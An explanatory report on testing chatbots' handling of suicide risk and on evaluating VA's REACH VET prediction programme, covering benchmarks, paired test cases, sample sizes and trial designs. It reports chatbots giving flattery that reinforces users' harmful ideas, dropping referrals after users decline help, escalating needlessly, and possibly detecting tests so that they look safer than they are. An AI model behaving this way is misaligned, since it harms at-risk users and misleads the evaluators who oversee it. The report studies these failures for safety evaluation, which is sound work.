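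RAND's team repeated the test in March 2026 with newer versions of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and Llama. *Suicide-Related Responses From AI Chatbots Through Application Programming Interfaces and Consumer-Facing Apps* (Cantor, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared the public websites with the programming interfaces (APIs) that other companies use to build products. On the websites, 4.6% of responses to very-high-risk questions were direct, compared with 24.8% through the APIs. For high-risk questions, the figures were 48% and 80%. A company that builds a chatbot on one of these models can't assume that it inherits the public website's protections. Gemini, the most reluctant of the three chatbots in the original test, now answered 74% of questions directly, so results for one version are a poor guide to the next.

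A direct answer can be safe. When a user asks for advice about their own suicidal thoughts, a reply that gives a crisis line and encourages them to call counts as direct, while "I can't help with that" counts as indirect. A lower rate of direct answers is therefore better for some questions and worse for others.

### Simulated conversations

Testing a chatbot with single questions can't show how it handles someone who reveals a danger gradually or turns down help. General medical benchmarks rarely cover this either. OpenAI's HealthBench (2025) has a category for emergency referrals, but suicidal thoughts and self-harm made up less than 0.7% of the queries in the health benchmarks that *The Validity Gap in Health AI Evaluation* (2026) examined. Only 9 of the 73 queries about suicidal thoughts came from the newer, conversational benchmarks.

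Several specialized tests now fill this gap. *VERA-MH* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2026) has one language model play 100 invented users and another grade the conversations. The grader answers up to 35 questions, mostly yes-or-no, about whether the chatbot noticed the risk, asked about it, guided the user to human care, was supportive, and was honest about being an AI. *K-Bench* (Vowels, Vowels and colleagues, 2026) also uses a model to play the user, in conversations that can involve domestic violence and substance misuse as well as suicide. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (Nepal, Heo and colleagues, 2026) uses a script in which the user keeps refusing help.

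| | Who wrote the cases | Who graded the replies | Agreement | Results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belli and colleagues | Clinicians set the users' risk levels and checked the profiles, and models wrote the details | A language model | 0.77 between clinicians, after correction for chance, and at least 0.77 between clinicians and model | Separate ratings on five dimensions, with no overall score |
| Rein and colleagues | Clinicians and crisis counsellors, 718 conversations | Three language models, by majority | Kappa of 0.64 between clinicians and 0.73 between clinicians and models | Best 88.4%, median 71.4%, lowest 41.2% |
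| Vowels and colleagues | Researchers, 200 cases | A language model | 89.4% between clinicians, 94.2% between model and clinicians' consensus | 81 to 99 overall, 52 to 96 on risk |
| Nepal and colleagues | Researchers and clinicians, 150 conversations per chatbot | A language model | 90.9% between model and one human rater | 99.7% of first replies referred the user to help |

Scores in different rows are not comparable. K-Bench's overall score includes qualities that nearly every model has, such as a supportive tone, while DistressBench requires steps that a clinician chose for each conversation. GPT-5.5 led K-Bench overall, Claude Fable 5 led it on risk, and Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 led DistressBench.

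In both benchmarks, models nevertheless recognized danger better than they followed it up. In K-Bench, the average score was 99.8 for clinical judgment but 79.9 for exploring the risk, which means asking how immediate it is and what might protect the person. In DistressBench, models that had fully recognized a crisis still missed at least one step towards help in 35.3% of cases. Most of these failures were partial, since the models did offer some route to a human in 94.5% of a sample of these conversations.

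Nepal and colleagues found much larger differences once the user declined help. Across 17 chatbots, the average number of refusals before the chatbot stopped recommending outside help ranged from 0.01 (Claude Opus 5.5) to 9.94 out of a possible 10 (Gemini 3.7 Flash). Neither extreme is clearly right. The Claude models kept asking whether the user was safe but rarely mentioned outside help again, while Gemini kept repeating the referral and almost never asked about safety after the user changed the subject. Only 2% of the replies that urged outside help asked what was stopping the person from seeking it. A written rule could easily require that question, which would be better than dropping the referral or repeating it.

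The grading models need checking too. *Competency of Large Language Models in Evaluating Appropriate Responses to Suicidal Ideation* (McBain, Cantor and colleagues, 2025) found that models from 2024 rated replies to suicidal people more leniently than experts did. The newer graders agree with clinicians about as well as clinicians agree with each other, or better. But part of that advantage comes from comparing the model with a consensus of clinicians, which reduces the effect of individual clinicians' errors.

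### Measuring both kinds of error

A system can fail to escalate when it should, or escalate when it shouldn't. Each needs its own rate:

- missed escalations = cases that needed a response and did not get it ÷ all cases that needed it
- needless escalations = cases that got a response they did not need ÷ all cases that did not need it

Designers should calculate both for each response in the rule, because a needless question and a needless message to a relative do very different amounts of harm. They shouldn't quote the PPV from a test in which half the users are in crisis, because the share is far lower in real use.

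Most of these tests mainly check for missed escalations. All the users in DistressBench are in distress, so a model isn't penalized for treating everyone as an emergency. VERA-MH includes ten users with no suicide risk, but if the grader finds no risk in a conversation, it marks every dimension "not relevant" and stops. A chatbot could give all ten a crisis line without lowering its rating. *From Clinical Judgment to Checkable Rules* also tests for overcaution by adding 500 borderline health prompts from a benchmark built to catch needless refusals.

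Paired cases test for both missed and unnecessary escalations. The two cases in a pair are identical except for one fact, and the system passes only if it handles both correctly. When only one case in each pair calls for escalation, a chatbot that always escalates gets half the cases right but fails every pair.

| What stays the same | What differs | What should happen |
|---|---|---|
| "I can't do this any more" | The user has an exam tomorrow, or has just said goodbye to their sister | The chatbot asks in both cases, and starts at a higher level in the second |
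| A farewell letter for a novel | The user later asks to put their own name on it, or does not | The chatbot asks about the user only in the first case |
| A message that mentions a plan | The user has named a trusted contact, or has not | A person reviews both, and can message a contact only in the first |
| A flagged patient's chart | The patient has an appointment tomorrow, or none for three months | The clinician talks to the patient tomorrow, or calls |
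| Any of these | The user's name, sex, ethnicity or dialect | Nothing changes |

Each important fact should also appear at different points across the test conversations, because models can lose track of it. In DistressBench, models scored 74.2% on single messages and 68.5% on conversations that mostly had three user messages, though the longer cases may simply have been harder. The same team also had testers try to make one model fail in 20 conversations of about 40 exchanges each. Eighteen contained at least one violation, most often flattery or agreement that reinforced the user's harmful ideas. Because the testers were trying to cause failures, this result is not an estimate of how often the model fails ordinary users.

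Language is a bigger gap, because all four tests in the table of simulated conversations are in English. Belli and colleagues warn against simply machine-translating their test, because indirect references to suicide differ between languages. A company that offers its chatbot in Spanish needs Spanish-speaking clinicians to write new cases, including euphemisms and jokes that a translator would miss. It also needs to check that the chatbot refers people to a crisis line that answers in Spanish.

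### How many tests are enough

A chatbot that passes 300 independent tests without a failure could still have a true failure rate of about 1%, because at that rate the chance of 300 passes in a row is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. Among the roughly one million ChatGPT users a week who show signs of suicidal planning or intent, a 1% failure rate would affect about 10,000 people. As a rule of thumb, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate after n tests without a failure is 3/n, so ruling out a rate of 0.1% takes about 3,000 tests.

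Smaller tests prove much less. *Copewell* (2026) reports that a mental wellness system caught 30 out of 30 crisis scenarios, which is compatible with missing almost one in ten. (It also describes false negatives that need more work, which is hard to reconcile with a perfect score.)

The tests must also be independent. The RAND questions produce thousands of responses, but only six of the questions are rated very high risk. When Stamatis and colleagues asked GPT-5.1 each of these six 100 times, it gave a direct answer 14% of the time, almost entirely because of one question, which it answered directly 81 times. Repeating the six questions shows how consistently the chatbot responds to them, but not how it would respond to other very-high-risk questions.

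### What the tests miss

**Simulated users** may not behave like people in danger. Vowels and colleagues found that their simulated users' language overlapped substantially with that of real people talking to a chatbot, but the real conversations came from studies that excluded anyone at risk. The comparison therefore doesn't show that the simulated suicidal users are realistic. Belli and colleagues left race out of their profiles because a model asked to play a member of a particular racial group may produce a stereotype. This precaution is reasonable, but it means their test can't show whether a chatbot treats ethnic groups differently.

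Experts disagree most about the cases where the rule's decision has the greatest consequences. In K-Bench, pairs of clinicians gave the same rating of suicide risk in 65.7% of comparisons, and across all types of risk they often disagreed about whether the risk was "high" or "imminent". The corresponding choice in the example rule is between messaging a trusted contact and calling emergency services. Rein and colleagues also asked clinicians to judge safety turn by turn, but dropped the results because agreement was barely above chance. A test should keep the cases on which experts disagree and accept any response that a substantial share of them would support.

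The experts' backgrounds also matter. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026) relied on 27 doctors to rate 375 exchanges. Of the ten who gave a specialty, six were family doctors or general practitioners, three were non-specialists and one was an anaesthesiologist. Their views are useful but may not match those of people who treat suicidal patients.

A chatbot can earn credit for automatically referring people to crisis lines, even when the referral doesn't help them. The scoring guide in *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026) rewards a chatbot for offering crisis numbers even if it has not first asked about the user's safety. All 17 chatbots that Nepal and colleagues tested would do well on that item, although they then behaved very differently. *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of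 Suicide Risk* (2025) warns that a chatbot that gives a number and withdraws may also make the person less willing to seek help. Longer replies can also inflate a score. The top model in DistressBench fell to seventh after scores were adjusted for length, though some of its extra words may have been useful.

**A model may detect that it is being tested**, especially if a user's first message closely follows a standard questionnaire. If it responds more cautiously during tests, it will look safer than it is. K-Bench keeps its cases secret, which stops developers from training on them, but a model can still recognize the style. The best check is to compare test results with an audit of real conversations, with strict limits on who can read those conversations.

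The people in the procedure need testing as well. VERA-MH grades only the chatbot's text, not pop-ups or human review, so a perfect rating wouldn't show that a reviewer would respond at four in the morning. A company can test this by sending staged cases through the real queue and timing the response, and a clinic can do the same with an invented patient. Staff should know that drills happen, and no drill should reach a real crisis line or the police.

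The rule needs to be tested again when the model changes. Nepal and colleagues compared five pairs of consecutive chatbot versions, and in every pair the newer version was quicker to stop recommending outside help.

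## Measuring whether people are better off

A procedure can pass every test before launch and still not help the people it flags. Comparing those people before and after the flag is not a reliable check, because it makes almost any programme look effective.

### Why people improve after a flag

REACH VET tends to flag people at a bad time in their lives. Many reach the top 0.1% just after a suicide attempt, a psychiatric discharge or an emergency visit, because these events raise their predicted risk. Most of them will have a calmer six months afterwards, whether or not anybody calls them. This is an example of regression to the mean, in which a group chosen for an extreme measurement usually has a less extreme one the next time.

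VA can measure the size of this effect by running the model on old records. McCarthy and colleagues applied it to records from March 2014 to December 2015, before the programme existed, and found 36,604 people it would have flagged. The share with a documented suicide attempt was 7 percentage points lower in the six months after the date they would have been flagged than in the six months before, and they averaged 0.72 fewer psychiatric admissions. Once REACH VET was running, the corresponding falls were 10 points and 0.77 admissions. Anyone who looked only at the before-and-after figures would attribute those falls entirely to the programme, although most of the improvement also happened without it.

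Other programmes for patients in crisis have the same problem. *Effectiveness of Social Needs Screening and Interventions in Clinical Settings* describes a randomized trial of intensive help, run by the Camden Coalition in New Jersey with 800 people who had repeated hospital stays. The help had no significant effect on readmissions within 180 days. *Hotspotters Project* describes a similar Dutch programme, in which researchers plan to observe patients for two to eight months before the help begins, to see how much they improve without it.

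### Subtracting what would have happened anyway

McCarthy and colleagues compared four groups, totalling 173,313 people, using a method called triple differences. Two groups were in the top 0.1% of risk at their facility, one before the programme and one during it (March 2017 to December 2018). The other two came from the same periods but ranked between the top 0.1% and the top 0.3%, just below the cut-off for being flagged by the programme.

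| Change in the share with a documented attempt, from the six months before to the six months after | 2014–2015, no programme | 2017–2018, REACH VET |
|---|---|---|
| Top 0.1% | −0.07 | −0.10 |
| Just below the cut-off | −0.03 | −0.04 |
| Difference between the two | −0.04 | −0.06 |

The changes in the table are the first set of differences. Subtracting the lower group's change from the top group's removes anything that affected both equally, such as a new screening policy. But the top group would have improved more anyway, because its members started out in a worse state. The 2014–2015 column shows how much more, and subtracting that as well gives the result:

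(−0.10 + 0.04) − (−0.07 + 0.03) = −0.02

By this estimate, the programme reduced the share of flagged people with a documented attempt by 2 percentage points over six months. The estimate adjusted for age and sex was −0.05, which the researchers describe as "a 5% reduction in the probability of documentation of a suicide attempt".

The figure is in percentage points, so the fall is much bigger than the relative fall of one-twentieth that the wording suggests. The estimates of about 17 fewer attempts a month and of a PPV of 5.4% without the programme are both based on a relative fall of 5%, so they probably understate the effect the evaluation found. Even a fall of 2 points would mean about 800 fewer people with a documented attempt among the 40,816 who entered the top tier in those 22 months.

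### The other results

The published estimates for other outcomes also change after adjustment, some of them a great deal.

| Outcome over six months | Unadjusted (95% interval) | Adjusted for age and sex |
|---|---|---|
| Completed outpatient appointments per person | +0.39 (0.09 to 0.70) | +0.31 (0.06 to 0.55) |
| Share of appointments missed | −1 point (−2 to −1) | −1 point (−2 to −1) |
| Psychiatric admissions per person | −0.06 (−0.08 to −0.05) | −0.08 (−0.10 to −0.05) |
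| Days with an emergency visit per person | −0.05 (−0.09 to −0.01) | −0.03 (−0.06 to −0.01) |
| New safety plan, among people without one | +3.6 points (2.7 to 4.6) | +7.7 points (5.6 to 9.7) |
| Death by suicide | +0.05 points (−0.04 to 0.15) | +0.07 points (−0.06 to 0.19) |
| Death from any cause | −0.09 points (−0.38 to 0.21) | 0.00 points (−0.01 to 0.01) |

Adjustment more than doubles the effect on attempts, which is odd because the groups were already close in age and sex, and the method compares each person's later months with their own earlier ones. In a simple linear model, adjusting for characteristics that don't change would not change the −0.02.

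The likely explanation is that the researchers used non-linear models, which estimate ratios, and then converted the ratios into percentage points. The result depends on the starting rate. A programme that prevents a fifth of attempts lowers a 10% rate by 2 points and a 25% rate by 5 points. The adjusted figure may therefore apply to someone of an age at which attempts are unusually common.

The last row of the table fits this explanation. Adjustment narrowed the interval for deaths from any cause about thirtyfold, far more than knowing people's age and sex could. Converting the ratios at a very young age, when hardly anyone dies, would produce such a narrow interval. This is a guess, since the main article doesn't say what age the conversion used, but it is a good reason to prefer the unadjusted −0.02.

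The gains in care were real but small, at one extra completed appointment for every three people flagged. Flagged people's completed appointments rose by 3.94 after the flag, less than the rise of 4.38 in the earlier period. The estimate is positive because the rise among people just below the cut-off shrank more, from 2.36 to 1.53. If REACH VET took staff time away from those people, their loss would appear in this estimate as a benefit to the people flagged.

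Safety plans became more common, but 83% of flagged people who had no plan still had none six months later. Safety plans are one of the programme's main responses, and if so many people go without one, the programme may have little effect on deaths even if the plans work.

### Two weaknesses in the result for attempts

Triple differences work only if the gap between the groups would have changed by the same amount in both periods without the programme. Nobody can observe that, but researchers can check whether the gap was changing similarly before anyone was flagged. McCarthy and colleagues looked at the two years before each person entered a group. Even after the extra subtraction, they found significant differences in trend for everything except the appointment measures, though they describe these differences as close to zero. But the estimated effect on attempts is only 2 points, so a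 small difference that continued after the flag could account for much of it.

The other weakness is that the researchers could count only the attempts VA had recorded. Closer attention to flagged patients could hide some of the benefit, but changes in recording could also create a benefit that isn't there. Suppose the programme did nothing, but VA recorded 40% more attempts in 2017–2018 than in 2014–2015, both before and after the flag. The falls of 7 and 3 points would then have become 9.8 and 4.2, and the calculation would give

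(−9.8 + 4.2) − (−7 + 3) = −1.6 points

which is almost the published result. The subtractions remove a change that adds the same number of points to both groups, but not one that multiplies both by the same amount. The actual falls did grow by similar proportions, from 7 to 10 and from 3 to 4. That doesn't prove that better recording was the cause, and the article has no measure of how much recording improved. But McCarthy and colleagues themselves call for more work on how fully VA facilities report attempts. The fall in psychiatric admissions is harder to explain this way, because admissions fell more than before in the top group and slightly less than before in the group below it.

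### Two years of follow-up on deaths

The first evaluation counted suicides for six months and only among people who entered a group by June 2018. It found 84 suicides among the 30,288 people flagged, or 0.28%. NIMH's *Study Shows REACH VET Program Effective for Veterans at High Risk* noted that a longer follow-up could be helpful, and VA has since done one.

*The REACH VET Program and Mortality Outcomes Among Veterans at High Risk* (Dent, Cooper and McCarthy, 2025) extended the comparison to veterans flagged up to June 2021 and used death certificates through the end of that year. It again compared the top 0.1% with people just below the cut-off, before and during the programme, using 266,246 observations. It measured the hazard ratio, which here is the death rate in the top group divided by the rate in the group below it, adjusted for age and sex. If REACH VET prevented deaths, this ratio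 should have fallen once the programme began.

| Follow-up | Suicides | Ratio before the programme | Ratio during it | Change in the ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 566 | 1.40 | 1.65 | × 1.18 (0.83 to 1.69) |
| 12 months | 841 | 1.34 | 1.68 | × 1.25 (0.94 to 1.67) |
| 24 months | 904 | 1.58 | 1.46 | × 0.92 (0.68 to 1.24) |

None of the changes was statistically significant. The results for deaths from any cause were close to 1 and more precise, with an interval of 0.95 to 1.12 at 24 months.

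Dent and colleagues suggest that the programme may prevent attempts without preventing deaths because people who die by suicide differ from those who survive an attempt. Those who die tend to be older, are more often men and have more physical illness. This explanation is plausible, but it assumes that attempts really fell. If better recording produced the fall, there is no discrepancy between attempts and deaths to explain.

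### Why deaths are so hard to study

Suppose VA ran a simple trial in which half of the flagged people got the usual REACH VET response and half did not. The number of people needed in each group is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

p₁ and p₂ are the death rates without and with the response. The 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% significance level, and the 0.84 to 80% power, which is an 80% chance of detecting an effect of the assumed size. If the response cut a six-month suicide rate of 0.28% by a fifth, to 0.224%, n would be about 126,000.

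REACH VET flags about 1,860 new people a month, so filling both groups would take more than 11 years. Detecting a 10% reduction would take about four times as many people, because the effect is half as large and the required sample size is inversely proportional to the square of the effect. Dent and colleagues estimate that their design would need about 1.4 million patients to detect a 10% difference over 12 months.

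A failure to find an effect on deaths is therefore weak evidence that there is none. A programme that prevented one suicide in ten would be well worth running, but neither evaluation could reliably have detected an effect of that size.

However, REACH VET probably did not prevent a large share of suicides among the people it flagged, and it could have had a modest effect in either direction. A 20% reduction lies outside Dent and colleagues' intervals at 6 and 12 months, although it is well inside the interval at 24 months. The first-year estimates suggest more deaths, but chance could easily explain that. The intervals also assume that the groups were comparable, and the researchers warn that they may not have fully accounted for underlying differences in risk.

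It is not yet clear whether predictive modelling leaves people better off, but *Congress Pushes VA to Expand Use of AI to Flag Suicide Risk* describes a measure that encourages more of it and provides $698 million for VA's suicide prevention programmes.

### The randomized trials

Two trials should give better evidence on attempts, though neither is large enough to settle the question of deaths.

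#### Three health systems

Stumbo and colleagues describe a trial of a risk model in the mental health clinics of Kaiser Permanente Northwest, Henry Ford Health in Detroit, and HealthPartners. The trial has a stepped-wedge design: every clinic begins with usual care and switches to the model in one of three randomly assigned waves, three to six months apart. Between the first and last waves, researchers can compare clinics that have the model with clinics still waiting for it. Comparing them over the same period matters because suicide attempts vary with the season and from year to year.

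The health systems' leaders chose this design because they didn't want some clinics to wait until the end of the study. According to the protocol, this design is less rigorous than assigning clinics to one condition throughout.

The main outcome is suicide attempts, fatal or not, within 90 and 180 days of a visit. One part of the protocol counts only visits at which the model flagged the patient, and another counts all visits. The choice matters a lot because the model is expected to flag only 4–5% of patients. If those patients accounted for a third of all attempts and the response prevented a fifth of their attempts, the rate across all patients would fall by only about 7%, from the expected 0.6% to 0.56%.

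According to the protocol, the trial also has more than 80% power to detect an absolute difference of 1.5 percentage points. A rate of 0.6% can't fall by 1.5 points, so this figure is either an error or applies only to flagged patients.

An independent board checks the trial's safety using a quarterly count of people who attempted suicide, pooled across all sites. A pooled count avoids revealing the result early, but it could easily miss harm like that in Simon's outreach trial, which was visible only in comparison with usual care. The board can also see interim results if it needs to decide whether to stop the trial.

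The registry entry copied by Syfrah (2023) gives 1 January 2026 as the completion date. No results appear to have been published as of early December 2026.

A related trial shows that this design can detect an effect on attempts. *Effectiveness of Integrating Suicide Care in Primary Care* (2024) analyzed a stepped-wedge trial at 19 primary care practices in Washington State. According to Kaiser Permanente's *Integrating suicide prevention*, attempts within 90 days fell by 25%, from 6.0 to 4.5 per 10,000 visits. The practices had added routine screening and follow-up, so the result supports asking people about suicide and acting on the answers. It doesn't show that a prediction model adds anything.

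#### The emergency department trial

The trial at Massachusetts General Hospital randomizes 4,000 emergency psychiatric patients instead of clinics, and clinicians see the risk score for only some of them. The score is the patient's predicted probability of attempting suicide in the next month. The main outcome is suicide attempts over six months. Researchers count these from both patient surveys and medical records, so they can find some attempts that the hospital never treated.

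Attempts are common enough in this group for a trial of 4,000 people to be useful. If 15% of the comparison patients attempted suicide within six months, then by the same formula a trial would need about 2,000 people in each group to detect a one-fifth reduction in attempts, compared with 126,000 for deaths in REACH VET.

The same clinicians may treat patients in both groups. If seeing scores makes them more careful with everyone, the trial will understate the benefit. The trial also excludes people who can't give informed consent, including those who are acutely intoxicated or severely psychotic, so it won't show how the score affects their care. According to Syfrah, the trial began in February 2025, and data collection for its main outcome should finish in June 2027.

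#### A trial VA could run

Neither trial tests REACH VET itself. In 2022, GAO listed a VA proposal to randomize patients within the programme to test whether outreach helps high-risk veterans who are losing contact with care, and whether skipping the review harms those already in close contact with staff. This is a good design because it withholds very little from patients. Many flagged veterans have been on the list before and already see a psychiatrist, and skipping another chart review for them would free staff time for people who have stopped coming.

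VA could also compare people ranked just above the cut-off with people ranked just below it. The two groups have nearly the same risk, but only those above it get a call, so the comparison is almost like a small trial. Few people at any one facility are that close to the cut-off, but VA could pool almost ten years of lists from its 141 facilities.

### What to track after launch

The near-perfect completion rates on the VA's dashboard would be just as high if the calls did no good. The yearly count of crisis referrals that California will require from chatbot companies also doesn't measure whether the referrals help.

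The operator should count harms separately. For a health system, these include involuntary admissions, police visits and people who stop attending appointments after a call. The operator should compare each rate with the rate among similar people who were not flagged, because flagged people will have more admissions anyway. Someone should also review each serious case, since a single police visit that went badly can reveal a fault in the procedure long before it shows in the rates.

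A chatbot company can randomly assign users to one of two reasonable versions of a response and, a week later, ask those who agreed to a follow-up how they are. The company can't tell from clicks on a crisis line link alone whether users are better off.

Complaints will reveal only some of the distress a programme causes. A person who found a call upsetting may not know that a model prompted it, or may stop answering the phone. The operator should therefore also survey a random sample of the people it contacted, including those who declined help. Someone other than the original caller should ask the questions. If calls upset 5% of people, about 15 of 300 replies would come from people who were upset. Those who don't reply may have had the worst experience, so a low figure would not prove that the calls are harmless.

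**Group differences** can arise in the model, in who answers the phone, or in how well the response works. In April 2022, according to GAO, VA was studying the model's accuracy and the programme's effects by age, sex and race, but neither study had a publication date. Two years later, journalists at The Fuller Project drew public attention to the treatment of women. Publishing such studies every year would let outsiders find problems sooner.

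The numbers for some groups will be small. The first evaluation's analysis of suicides included 2,010 flagged women, of whom five or six would have died by suicide within six months if their rate had been the same as everyone else's. No analysis can reliably detect a difference in the programme's effect from so few deaths. VA would have to combine several years of data and look at more common outcomes, such as attempts and successful contacts.

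**Drift** is a gradual loss of accuracy as patients, treatments or record-keeping change. It could easily go unnoticed in REACH VET, because the list always contains 0.1% of patients. If a software update stopped recording emergency visits, the list would be just as long but would contain different people. An operator can detect this within a month by checking how often each input is missing, how the scores are distributed and how many names are new. Checking accuracy takes longer, because the operator has to wait for outcomes. When VA replaces a model, as it did in June 2025, it should keep the old one running in the background for a while and have clinicians review the patients who dropped off the list.

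The response can also change over time. A call that takes 20 minutes in the first year may take five in the third, and the dashboard would record both as successful outreach.

**Outcomes among people not flagged** are the easiest to neglect, because no one is assigned to follow them. In data from Harris and colleagues, about 98% of the people who died by suicide were not on REACH VET's list. The systematic review *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm* found that such models classify as low risk more than half of the people who later go to hospital for self-harm or die by suicide.

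An operator can't rely on its own staff to report suicides. VA facilities report only about one in three of them, as McCarthy notes, so VA has to match its records against death certificates. This takes years, so the follow-up published in July 2025 could include deaths only through 2021. In the meantime, VA can review the deaths it knows about and check whether the person's record contained a warning that the model did not use, or no warning at all.

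It should also track the care of people just below the cut-off. In 2014–2015, their outpatient mental health visits rose by only 0.15 per person in the six months after they reached that rank. In 2017–2018, with REACH VET running, they fell by 3.09. The rise among people in the top 0.1% also shrank, from 7.42 visits to 4.73, so a general change in VA care may explain both. But if staff made time for flagged veterans by seeing fewer of the others, the programme reduced care for people who were nearly as likely to need help.
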